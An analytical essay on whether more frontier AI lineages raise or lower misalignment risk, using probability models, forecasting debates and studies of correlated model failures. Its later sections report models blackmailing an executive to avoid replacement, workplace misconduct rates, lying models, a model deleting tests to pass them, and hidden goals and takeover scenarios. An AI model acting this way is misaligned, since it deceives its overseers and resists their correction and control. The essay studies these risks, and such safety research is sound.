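# Do More Independent Frontier AI Developers Raise or Lower the Risk of a Misalignment Catastrophe?

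## What is a frontier AI lineage, and what is the disagreement about?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They converse, write software, do research and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies build them, each with its own staff, computers and trade secrets. Many researchers fear that a future model could pursue goals nobody gave it and escape human control, and they disagree about whether having several independent developers makes that more or less likely. Some think every separate effort is another chance to build something dangerous, and that competition makes all the developers less careful. Others expect rival developers and their systems to catch and stop a dangerous model.

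A *lineage*, the useful unit in this dispute, is a family of AI models that one developer builds over successive generations using its own base models, data and training methods. A base model is the large neural network that a developer first trains on an enormous body of text and other data, before shaping it into a product. Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models are three separate lineages. Developers carry code, data and habits from each generation to the next, and they can carry over mistakes too.

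### Who builds them in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and they are close together. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the three had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. The firm Artificial Analysis runs models through a set of benchmarks and combines the results into a single score, the Intelligence Index. On version 4.3 of the index, from autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48.

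Google's place in that order has changed a lot. In early September its best model ranked tenth on the index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), and Meta's chief AI officer was publicly mocking the company. Google has since launched its Gemini 4 models. It listed one of them, Neon, at 61 points on the Artificial Analysis index, on a launch slide that the programmer Simon Willison described on his weblog. The slide doesn't give the index version, so the 61 shouldn't be compared with the 53s. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models.

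According to the research organisation Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Chinese developers matter more than one would expect from that lag because many of their models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained network and anyone with enough hardware can run or alter a copy. The best-known families are GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models only four months behind the best closed ones, on average, in the first part of 2026. There are therefore between three and about eight frontier lineages, depending on how far behind a developer can be and still count.

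### Companies, families and copies

People who argue about "many AIs" may be counting companies, model families or running copies, and these counts can differ greatly. The six highest scores that Artificial Analysis listed for version 4.3 belong to six models but only three lineages, since three of the models are Anthropic's and two are OpenAI's. Google sells Gemini 4 as Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen, which differ in price, speed and intended use but belong to one lineage.

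Copies multiply even faster, because a developer can run thousands of instances of one model at once, all with the same trained network and therefore the same flaws. Writers often compare building an AI system, which may turn out aligned or misaligned, to a *draw* from an urn of balls whose colours are hidden. In this comparison, a million copies of one model count as a single draw.

The number of companies can also differ from the number of lineages. A start-up that adapts somebody else's open-weight model adds a company without adding a lineage. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) considered the opposite case, in which one developer builds several AIs. He argued that if having multiple AIs helped with safety, it might be better for a single developer to build all of them, because it could keep them balanced in capability. He granted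 that these AIs would probably be more alike than systems from separate developers, and so more prone to fail together.

### Misaligned systems and people who seize power

A *misaligned system* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A mild case would be a coding assistant that gets a program to pass its tests by deleting the tests. In the case that worries people most, the system understands that humans would correct its goal if they knew about it, and acts to prevent that. A *takeover* occurs when one or more AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. Several systems from different companies could do this together.

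A misalignment catastrophe is different from people using AI to grab power. Bostrom distinguished the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people and institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good. If a company's chief executive used a perfectly obedient AI to overpower a government, the company would have solved the control problem, but the result could still be terrible. Cotra describes a similar case, in which a state's police and army depend on one company's AI, which has been trained to be loyal to the company. That AI is not misaligned in the sense used above, because it does exactly what its developer wanted.

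Adding developers can lower one of the two risks while raising the other. Cotra notes that keeping several companies at the same level would be one way to stop any single company from becoming too powerful, but a tighter race leaves less slack for alignment work and so raises the risk of AI takeover. A person can consistently want many developers as a check on human power while believing that having many makes a misalignment catastrophe more likely.

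### One dominant system or several

Two more terms, *unipolar* and *multipolar*, come from international relations, where they describe a world with one great power and a world with several. Bostrom applied the distinction to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he called a scenario multipolar when no single agent takes over the world, and he allowed that people might bring one about on purpose for safety. In AI debates, a unipolar world is one in which a single AI system or project dominates, and a multipolar world is one in which several have comparable power. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with, for example, a few nationalised projects somewhere in the middle.

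Bostrom's related term "singleton" causes some confusion. He uses it for a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level, which could in principle be democratic. The AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* uses the narrower term "AI singleton" for a single AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. A person could therefore hope for a singleton in Bostrom's sense while dreading an AI singleton.

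Whether several developers today will lead to a multipolar world depends on timing. In a simple model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first very powerful system, if it seeks power, has reason to disable its rivals before they can resist. It succeeds if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the second system's lag behind it plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. A unipolar outcome is almost certain with an average attack time of 6 units, a defence time of 3 and a lag of 60, but its probability falls to about 0.3 per cent with an attack time of 30, a defence time of 3 and a lag of 15. More developers tend to mean a shorter lag, which is how the number of lineages affects the outcome in this model.

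### The two arguments

The argument that more lineages raise the risk has five premises. (1) Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a very capable system will be aligned, so any lineage might turn out to be misaligned. (2) One misaligned system can cause a catastrophe if nobody contains it, and the existence of well-behaved systems elsewhere does not by itself undo the damage. (3) Lineages fail at least partly independently, so each one adds some risk of its own. (4) More competitors mean more *racing*, in which developers move faster or spend less on safety because rivals might get ahead, and racing makes every lineage more likely to be misaligned. (5) Extra developers and their systems do not improve containment enough to offset the added risk. Therefore each additional lineage makes a misalignment catastrophe more likely.

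The argument that more lineages lower the risk starts from the same uncertainty. (1) Any lineage may turn out misaligned, including the only one, so a world with a single project depends entirely on that project's lineage being aligned. (2) Lineages differ enough that they seldom go wrong in the same way at the same time. (3) Rival developers have the expertise and the commercial motive to detect and expose one another's dangerous systems. (4) A misaligned system is less likely to take over if comparably powerful systems oppose it, and those systems will mostly side with humans instead of *colluding*, that is, cooperating with it against the people they serve. (5) The resulting increase in *containment probability*, the chance that somebody stops a misaligned system before it causes a catastrophe, outweighs the added risk from racing and from having more lineages that could be misaligned.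 Therefore additional lineages make a misalignment catastrophe less likely.

The two arguments are mostly about different quantities. The chance of catastrophe is roughly the chance that some system goes wrong multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it. The first argument is that more lineages make it more likely that some system goes wrong, and the second is that they make it more likely that someone stops it. Both could be right, in which case the answer depends on the sizes of the two effects. Both effects also depend on how independent the lineages are. If lineages share causes of failure, an extra one adds less new risk and also less protection.

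The optimistic position reached a wide public in December 2015, with the founding of OpenAI. In its founding statement, as it now appears on the company's website, OpenAI (2015) wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the announcement, quoted a more cautious ending, "as is possible safely". Elon Musk, one of the founders, told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", a remark that Bostrom quotes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, similarly told Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, that he thought it safer to have more experts with a shared awareness of the work than to let commercial companies monopolise it. He also opposed top-down restraints on research, "at least right now".

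Musk was talking about misuse by people, and Karpathy mainly about monopoly and bad incentives, so Bostrom treated Musk's remark as part of the political problem. Later in his paper, he criticised a version of the argument that concerns misalignment. It holds that if many AIs have similar capabilities, one whose controls fail will find it harder to do extreme damage because the others, presumably still under human control, will constrain it. Bostrom found this "quite problematic". He observed that the existence of many competing humans did little for other hominid species. He also doubted that a balance of power among AIs would last, at least without a state strong enough to enforce the law on them. The same paper contains an early form of the opposing argument, that the more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards.

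### What "more lineages" can mean

A government that wanted more lineages could divide the existing stock of compute (the chips that train and run AI models) among more developers. Each would have less compute, the frontier would probably advance more slowly than if one project had it all, and the limited supply of safety researchers would be spread thinner. Alternatively, a new investor could buy additional chips and found another company. The established developers would then keep all their compute, total effort would grow, and every developer would have one more competitor. Even if both routes add the same number of lineages, the pressure on each developer may be quite different. A third route is to publish methods and code. Bostrom expected this to bring more developers close to the frontier, with compute and data as the main remaining differences between them, and also to make their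 systems more alike. The number of companies would then rise faster than the number of developers whose systems are truly independent.

The effect of adding a developer also depends on how many there already are. When there is only one, no outsider has built anything comparable, so the second and third add a kind of watcher that didn't exist before. An eighth adds less as a watcher, but pessimists would still count it as a full extra chance of catastrophe. Each new developer also shortens the lag between the first and second to reach a given capability by less than the one before. If n developers reach that capability at random times within the same year, the expected lag is 12/(n+1) months. That is three months for three developers and a little over one month for ten, so the seven extra developers together shorten the lag by less than two months.

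Adding lineages does not always bring diminishing returns in protection, though. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new system has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, which they consider the better bet as long as the systems do not fight long wars with humans as the casualties. Their reasoning relies on the law of large numbers, and three systems are too few for that law to apply. If each lineage's chance is independent, and copies of a single model count as one lineage, the probability that no system is aligned is 90 per cent with one lineage, 73 per cent with three and 35 per cent with ten. The step from three to ten therefore helps more than the step from one to three. If each system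 instead has a one-half chance of being aligned, the probabilities are 50, 12.5 and 0.1 per cent, and the step from one to three helps more.

Even a correct count of lineages can mislead if some are well behind. A developer six months behind still adds another chance of misalignment, and its system may become dangerous when it catches up. In the meantime, though, that system may be too weak to restrain the leader's. Cotra expects that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in calendar time will become a much larger gap in capability, perhaps so large that no other company's systems can defend against the leader's. There could then be eight frontier lineages, each with its own chance of misalignment, but with none of the other seven able to contain the leader's system.

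## Does each additional lineage add another chance of catastrophe?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar considered whether the United States should merge its frontier developers into one project or close all but the leader. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Davidson and Hadshar thought the answer was very unclear but leaned against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also did not expect a merger to reduce the risk of AI takeover much. A commenter replied that they had missed the argument that every additional project is another draw from an urn.

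More draws mean a higher chance that somebody pulls out a misaligned system. How much higher depends on the proportion of misaligned systems in the urn, which depends partly on how good alignment research is. The commenter also thought that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one does good, because destroying or subduing humanity is easier than protecting it. An aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one would therefore give little protection. The commenter preferred a tightly controlled process in which people inspect each system, put the aligned ones to work on alignment research, and draw again only when they are confident about the next one.

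The commenter was applying Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from easily available materials. In the AI version, each ball is a particular system rather than a whole technology. Bostrom's black ball is usually dangerous because some people will choose to misuse it, but a misaligned system is dangerous even if nobody wants to misuse it. Frontier systems are also so expensive that only a few organisations can build them, and a government could plausibly count and limit them.

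### Racing and the unilateralist's curse

The urn argument doesn't depend on racing. Three developers who had never heard of one another, each working as carefully as it would alone, would still make three draws. The commenter says racing would make things worse because developers would cut corners on safety, which raises the proportion of misaligned systems in the urn, and would draw more often for fear of losing.

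A related problem is the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose five developers are considering the same dangerous experiment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 41 per cent, even though a typical developer would decline. The problem comes from differences in belief, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Bostrom has a similar worry that, with more developers near the frontier, at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards.

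If the five developers pooled their judgements and followed the majority, they would mostly escape the unilateralist's curse, but that wouldn't help with the urn. The commenter drew this distinction in a follow-up, using the example of a draw with a 5 per cent risk of misalignment. Even if all five developers correctly agreed on that figure, the chance of at least one misaligned system would be 23 per cent if each of them made a draw.

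### How many systems have to go wrong?

The comment gives no formula for catastrophe, but basic probability makes the argument precise. Let N be the number of lineages and p the chance that each one is misaligned, and suppose for now that they fail independently. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, the world is safe only if all N lineages are aligned. If each lineage independently has probability p of being misaligned, the risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 0.2, the risk is 20 per cent for one lineage, 49 per cent for three and 67 per cent for five. Each extra lineage adds less risk than the one before. The second adds 16 percentage points and the fifth adds 8, because an extra misaligned system makes a difference only when all the others are aligned.

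Suppose instead that a catastrophe requires every lineage to be misaligned, perhaps because a single aligned system could protect everyone. The risk is then p^N, which falls quickly as lineages are added. A contributor to *genericmodel's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, applied this rule to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an American and a Chinese company race and their AIs jointly design a successor. The contributor compared p², the chance of a misaligned successor, with q, the chance that one careful developer would produce a misaligned system. If p is 0.2, then p² is 4 per cent, and the careful developer is the safer choice only if q is lower than that. But the contributor thought that *AI 2027* assumes p is close to one and q is close to zero. If p is 0.95, the second company only reduces the risk from 95 to about 90 per cent.

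A third possibility is that the majority decides, as it might if the aligned and misaligned systems fought and the larger side won. More lineages then lower the risk if p is below one half and raise it if p is above. With p at 0.2, the risk falls from 20 per cent for one lineage to 10 per cent for three and 6 per cent for five. With p at 0.6, it rises from 60 per cent to 65 per cent and then 68 per cent. The same mathematics underlies Condorcet's jury theorem, in which a larger jury is more reliable if each juror is right more often than not, and less reliable if each is wrong more often than not.

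| A catastrophe happens if | p | One lineage | Three lineages | Five lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any lineage is misaligned | 0.2 | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| most lineages are misaligned | 0.2 | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| all lineages are misaligned | 0.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| any lineage is misaligned | 0.6 | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| most lineages are misaligned | 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| all lineages are misaligned | 0.6 | 60% | 22% | 8% |

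People who agree completely about how hard alignment is can still disagree about whether a fourth developer would raise or lower the risk. If p = 0.2 and the number of lineages rises from one to five, the risk more than triples under one rule and almost disappears under another.

Perhaps only the first very powerful system matters. Another reader, commenting on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, argued that if AI takeover is likely, or if the gap between human-level and superhuman AI is small, the number of projects close to AGI hardly matters, and only the quality of the first to arrive does. Suppose three lineages have misalignment chances of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. If only the first matters and each is equally likely to come first, the risk is 20 per cent. If the least careful lineage is certain to come first, the risk is 30 per cent. If any misaligned lineage could cause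 a catastrophe, the risk is about 50 per cent. When only the first system matters, an extra developer does harm mainly if it is both fast and careless, or if it hurries the others.

The commenter who proposed the urn argument applied similar arithmetic to theft. If a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single national project, but a 33 per cent chance with each of three separate companies, the chance of at least one theft from the companies is 70 per cent. The thief's chance at each company would have to drop to about 21 per cent for the three companies to be as secure as the one project. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, so it isn't clear which arrangement is harder to steal from. A stolen copy is the same draw from the urn, but the thief may run it with fewer safeguards or train it further, which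 could amount to a new draw.

### How much containment would several lineages need?

The rule that one misaligned system is enough assumes that nobody ever stops one. Let c be the containment probability for any given misaligned system. A lone project has no rivals to step in, so take c to be zero in that case. With several lineages, each one causes a catastrophe with probability p(1 − c), and the total risk is

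1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^N.

The risk from a lone project is simply p. Several lineages are therefore safer than one if c is greater than

1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(1/N)] / p.

With p at 0.2, three lineages are safer than one only if c exceeds about 64 per cent, and five are safer only if it exceeds about 78 per cent. When p is small, the threshold is approximately 1 − 1/N. Three lineages produce about three times as many misaligned systems as one, so the world has to stop at least two of every three to break even.

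Suppose there are two lineages, and only an aligned lineage can stop a misaligned one. The second lineage can help if it is aligned and the first is misaligned, and it can do harm if it is misaligned and the first is aligned. If both lineages have the same p, these two cases are equally likely. The second lineage is therefore worth having if an aligned system stops a misaligned one more than half the time, whatever the value of p. Two people with very different views about how hard alignment is should agree about a second lineage if they agree about how often an aligned system would stop a misaligned one.

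In the general formula, a higher p lowers the threshold for c. If p is 0.6, three lineages are safer than one as long as c is above 56 per cent, because a single project would probably have failed anyway. But if most lineages are misaligned, fewer aligned ones are left to contain them, so c will probably be lower too.

If c does not change with the number of lineages, every lineage after the second adds risk. With p at 0.2 and c at 70 per cent, the risk is 20 per cent for one lineage, 12 per cent for two, 17 per cent for three, 27 per cent for five and 31 per cent for six. To make six lineages as safe as two, c would have to rise to about 90 per cent. When Davidson returned to the comment thread in 2025, he also thought that two projects were probably better than one and probably better than six, though he relied on judgement and not on this formula.

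Setting c to zero for a lone project favours the case for more lineages, because a single project could monitor its own systems and a government could shut it down. If these safeguards worked half the time, a lone project with p at 0.2 would have a risk of 10 per cent, and three lineages would need a c of about 83 per cent to match it. Three developers would have internal safeguards too, so rivals would only have to raise c from 50 to about 83 per cent.

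### Can one good project save the others?

Hadshar replied to the urn comment that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that it wasn't obvious that going from one project to two or three did net harm. Hadshar also found a misaligned system with no rivals more worrying than misaligned systems in a world with powerful aligned ones. Davidson said the commenter was assuming that "one bad apple spoils the bunch", but found it just as plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible developer could find and share a method of alignment that keeps working as systems improve, produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training leads to power-seeking AI by default, or develop safety practices cheap enough for its competitors to copy.

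If an aligned lineage could always prevent catastrophe, catastrophe would require every lineage to be misaligned. If it never could, a single misaligned lineage would be enough. The truth may lie between the two. With three lineages and p at 0.2, there is a 48 per cent chance that some are aligned and others misaligned. Three lineages are then safer than one if the aligned developers prevent catastrophe in more than 60 per cent of these mixed cases.

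The commenter estimated that a shared alignment solution would have about a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for convincing evidence of danger and 20 per cent for good development practices. Each estimate assumes that the event in question happens. If a developer with a solution had only an even chance of sharing it, the 75 per cent would fall to about 38 per cent, well short of 60. Meaningfully changing the risk is also less than removing it. Other help from an aligned developer could make up some of the shortfall.

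The commenter doubted that a company would share its solution, since that would hand valuable intellectual property to competitors. Over the previous year, they had seen companies publish plenty of safety research without direct applications, but little relevant to their products. Davidson conceded that companies might not share, although many have missions that would favour it. He thought that an aligned AI would be useful even so, because its developer could use it to test whether other companies' AIs were aligned.

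They also disagreed about what evidence of danger would achieve. The commenter thought it might lead the government to stop the other companies from building more capable systems, which the commenter regarded as a form of centralisation. It might instead persuade the people running the other projects, and that would gain one to three years before open-source developers and others caught up. Davidson expected much more from strong evidence that AI systems scheme by default. He thought it would change attitudes among engineers, executives, regulators and open-source developers, and that researchers could run experiments to find out what causes the scheming. He thought closing four of the top five companies at random would make such a discovery meaningfully less likely.

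Davidson also said that he would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The single project has a 60 per cent risk of misalignment. With five projects, three are misaligned, and all three must be contained if the other two cannot persuade them to adopt the solution. If the three cases are independent, the chance of containing each one must be above about 74 per cent to bring the total risk below 60 per cent. Davidson's preference is therefore easy to defend if the solution spreads before the other three systems become dangerous, but otherwise it depends on containment being this reliable.

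Commercial pressure might help the solution spread. Davidson suggested that a developer that could prove its AI was aligned would win customers. The commenter compared this to ratings of companies' social and environmental conduct, which have a modest effect on what people buy, and guessed that fewer than 500 people could check such a proof. Davidson answered that customers benefit personally from an aligned AI and could rely on a regulator or a government AI safety institute to check the proof.

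In 2025 the commenter reported becoming more pessimistic about customers, because several companies had released models that blatantly lied, including OpenAI's o3, and many people, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable. Customers might get even less warning of a badly misaligned model, since a model that is hiding its goals would behave well in everyday use. Davidson agreed that this was a reason to be more pessimistic, but only slightly, because an ordinary government-led project would probably not do much better. He had also become more worried about racing.

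Davidson thought the good apple would win "by a large margin" at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years, some of which have already passed, but that this could easily reverse once superhuman AI could design world-ending weapons. The commenter disagreed even about the near term. On Davidson's view, a number of developers that is reassuring early on could become dangerous later.

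### A single project also draws more than once

An aligned model can have a misaligned successor in the same lineage, so a developer risks misalignment again whenever it trains a larger base model or changes its training methods. A lone project that builds six powerful generations takes this risk six times, and so do three lineages that build two generations each. If each generation has an independent 5 per cent chance of being misaligned and no misaligned model is contained, the total risk of catastrophe is 26 per cent in both cases.

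Merging the developers therefore reduces the number of draws only if the merged project builds fewer new models, which it might well do. One reader of the essay thought centralisation would slow AI progress massively. Davidson and Hadshar were less sure, because a single project would have more bureaucracy and less innovation but could also pool everyone's compute, and because China might speed up in response. A slower project makes fewer draws per year, but it may make just as many on the way to a given level of capability.

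The order of the draws also matters, and it gives a single project an advantage if it waits between draws. Suppose an aligned first generation helps researchers reduce the risk of each later draw from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A lone project that makes six draws takes the first at 5 per cent and the other five at 1 per cent, for a total risk of about 10 per cent. Three lineages that build their first generations at the same time take three draws at 5 per cent and three at 1 per cent, for a total risk of about 17 per cent. This was the point of the commenter's controlled process, in which people learn from each draw before making the next. But a national project afraid of losing to China might not wait long enough to learn from its earlier draws.

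Several developers could also take turns if someone required them to. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that developers could need a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable AI. The commenter would count regulation that strict as centralisation, while Davidson uses the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training. The urn argument supports limiting how many powerful systems people build and how quickly, and merging the companies is only one way to do that.

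## Do different lineages fail independently?

Most of the calculations so far assume that lineages fail independently. But developers train on much of the same internet, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so a flaw in one lineage may well appear in another. *Correlated failure* occurs when several lineages fail because of a shared cause. The more common it is, the less an extra developer adds to either the risk or the protection.

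### How separate developers come to share flaws

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a comparison of forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, suggests three reasons why the models make similar errors. They all learn from large portions of the public internet. They all use the same neural network design, the transformer. And their developers all use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. If raters for every developer prefer answers that agree with them, models from every lineage may learn to flatter users.

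Methods also spread between companies through papers and people. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers still move among the leading developers, bringing their knowledge of what worked. This usually helps, but a technique that made models look aligned without making them aligned would spread the same way, and probably fast, since it would pass everyone's tests.

Cotra expects even the AI systems that run rival countries' militaries to be trained in broadly similar ways, which could easily give them incentives to undermine human control. The American and Chinese systems might then both be misaligned, even if they had different goals.

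A more direct route is *distillation*, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Outside programmers have trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which gives these examples, warns that a teacher's exploitable defects may pass unnoticed to every student. It proposes measuring the diversity of a group of models by the number of distinct attacks needed to break most of them. By this measure, a group of ten models has little diversity if one attack breaks nine of them.

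### Traits hidden in a teacher's data

Distillation can also transmit traits that nobody can see in the data, an effect called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a student model on the remaining lists. The student often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

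In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported finding the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed. Tang, Anand and Paulo summarise the explanation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). If two networks start from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then under suitable conditions, training one to imitate the other's output makes it more like the other overall, whatever the output is about.

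Later experiments mostly support the importance of a common base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another open model, OLMo. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used letter counting as the hidden trait. A student with the teacher's base gained 17 percentage points in accuracy, or 33 in a variant of the training, while a student with a different base gained nothing. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found some transfer between different bases. When a Qwen model wrote the number lists, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from zero.

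Tang and colleagues found that preferences transferred weakly even between small models with different designs and training data. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students developed a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the designs differed, 14 per cent did, and the median gain was 2.5 points. But when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, instead of from finished text, sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. A rival can easily obtain those probabilities from an open-weight model, but usually not from a closed one.

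Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did produce it by training all the weights of a very small model. Nobody has shown that a dangerous goal would pass between two frontier lineages through meaningless data. Start-ups that all fine-tune the same open-weight model are more exposed to one another's hidden traits than Anthropic and OpenAI are. However, a flaw that shows in ordinary text can pass between lineages, because any student model can imitate it.

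### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. It compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options per question, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

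Having the same developer made surprisingly little difference to how often two models shared errors. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. A rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with an increase in agreement of more than 5 points. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models, so an outsider would have counted them as separate lineages.

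Better models also seem to err more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy, since two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Zero means no more agreement than independence would produce, and 1 is the maximum. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, so that a company's habit of reusing its own work wouldn't distort the result. Similarity rose with accuracy, especially among models trained to follow instructions. A different architecture, Mamba, did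 not seem to add much diversity. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish why the trend exists.

These figures depend on how often one expects independent models to agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions can change drastically with that baseline, and with the choice of models and questions. Models with nothing else in common will give the same wrong answer to a question if that answer is tempting enough. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for this using how often other models gave the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, agreement on errors still exceeded the baseline. On a scale where zero is chance, the average score was about 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the least alike. Similarity was measured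 by how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' texts together. The adjustment doesn't remove the effect of questions that are hard for every model, so some of the remaining agreement may be harmless.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found even more similarity between models' forecasts. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. This probably overstates how similar the models are, because a surprising outcome makes all sensible forecasters err in the same direction.

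The evidence is clearer for copies of a single model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents running the same model bet on 50 questions, and estimated that they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That fits the practice of counting a million copies as one draw.

### Do shared mistakes mean shared goals?

None of these tests measures a model's goals. A wrong answer about chemistry usually comes from a gap in the training data or a misleading answer choice, whereas a misaligned goal would come mostly from what training rewarded. Two models could therefore miss all the same chemistry questions and still pursue different goals. Models that seldom make the same factual error could also both have learned to deceive their raters, because the raters were easy to deceive in both cases.

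The test results show that companies with separate staff and trade secrets can unintentionally end up with similar models, which is a good reason not to assume that those models fail independently. But the results don't provide a correlation that anyone could use for misalignment.

A shared cause, such as bad training data, need not affect every model the same way, either. Earlier researchers found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on tasks unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested this on models of several sizes and families. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned, and its base version became partially misaligned. Seven other models, with between 4 and 120 billion parameters, did not. Size may explain some of the difference.

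### Does the same misconduct recur?

Direct comparisons of misbehaviour are better evidence. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model's goal conflicted with the company's new direction, and the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. This similarity is striking because Anthropic had refined the scenario by testing it on its own models. But GPT-4o blackmailed the executive in only 15 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10 per cent. The researchers had also closed off ethical ways for the model to achieve its goals.

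*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five developers in 35 less dramatic workplace scenarios, each with a threat to the model and an opportunity to misbehave. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62 per cent of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 55 per cent. Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about a third, the four OpenAI models in 4 to 19 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2 per cent. Misbehaviour seems to depend a great deal on the developer here, unlike in the Helm results.

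Whether these failures count as correlated depends on how often a model must misbehave to count as failing. If the threshold is more than 1 per cent of runs, nine of the ten models fail, including at least one from every developer, but only Google's two models fail if it is 50 per cent. The urn picture leaves out this choice because it treats each ball as simply good or bad. The low threshold is the relevant one for a catastrophe that a single bad decision by one of a million copies could start, and at that threshold the lineages fail together.

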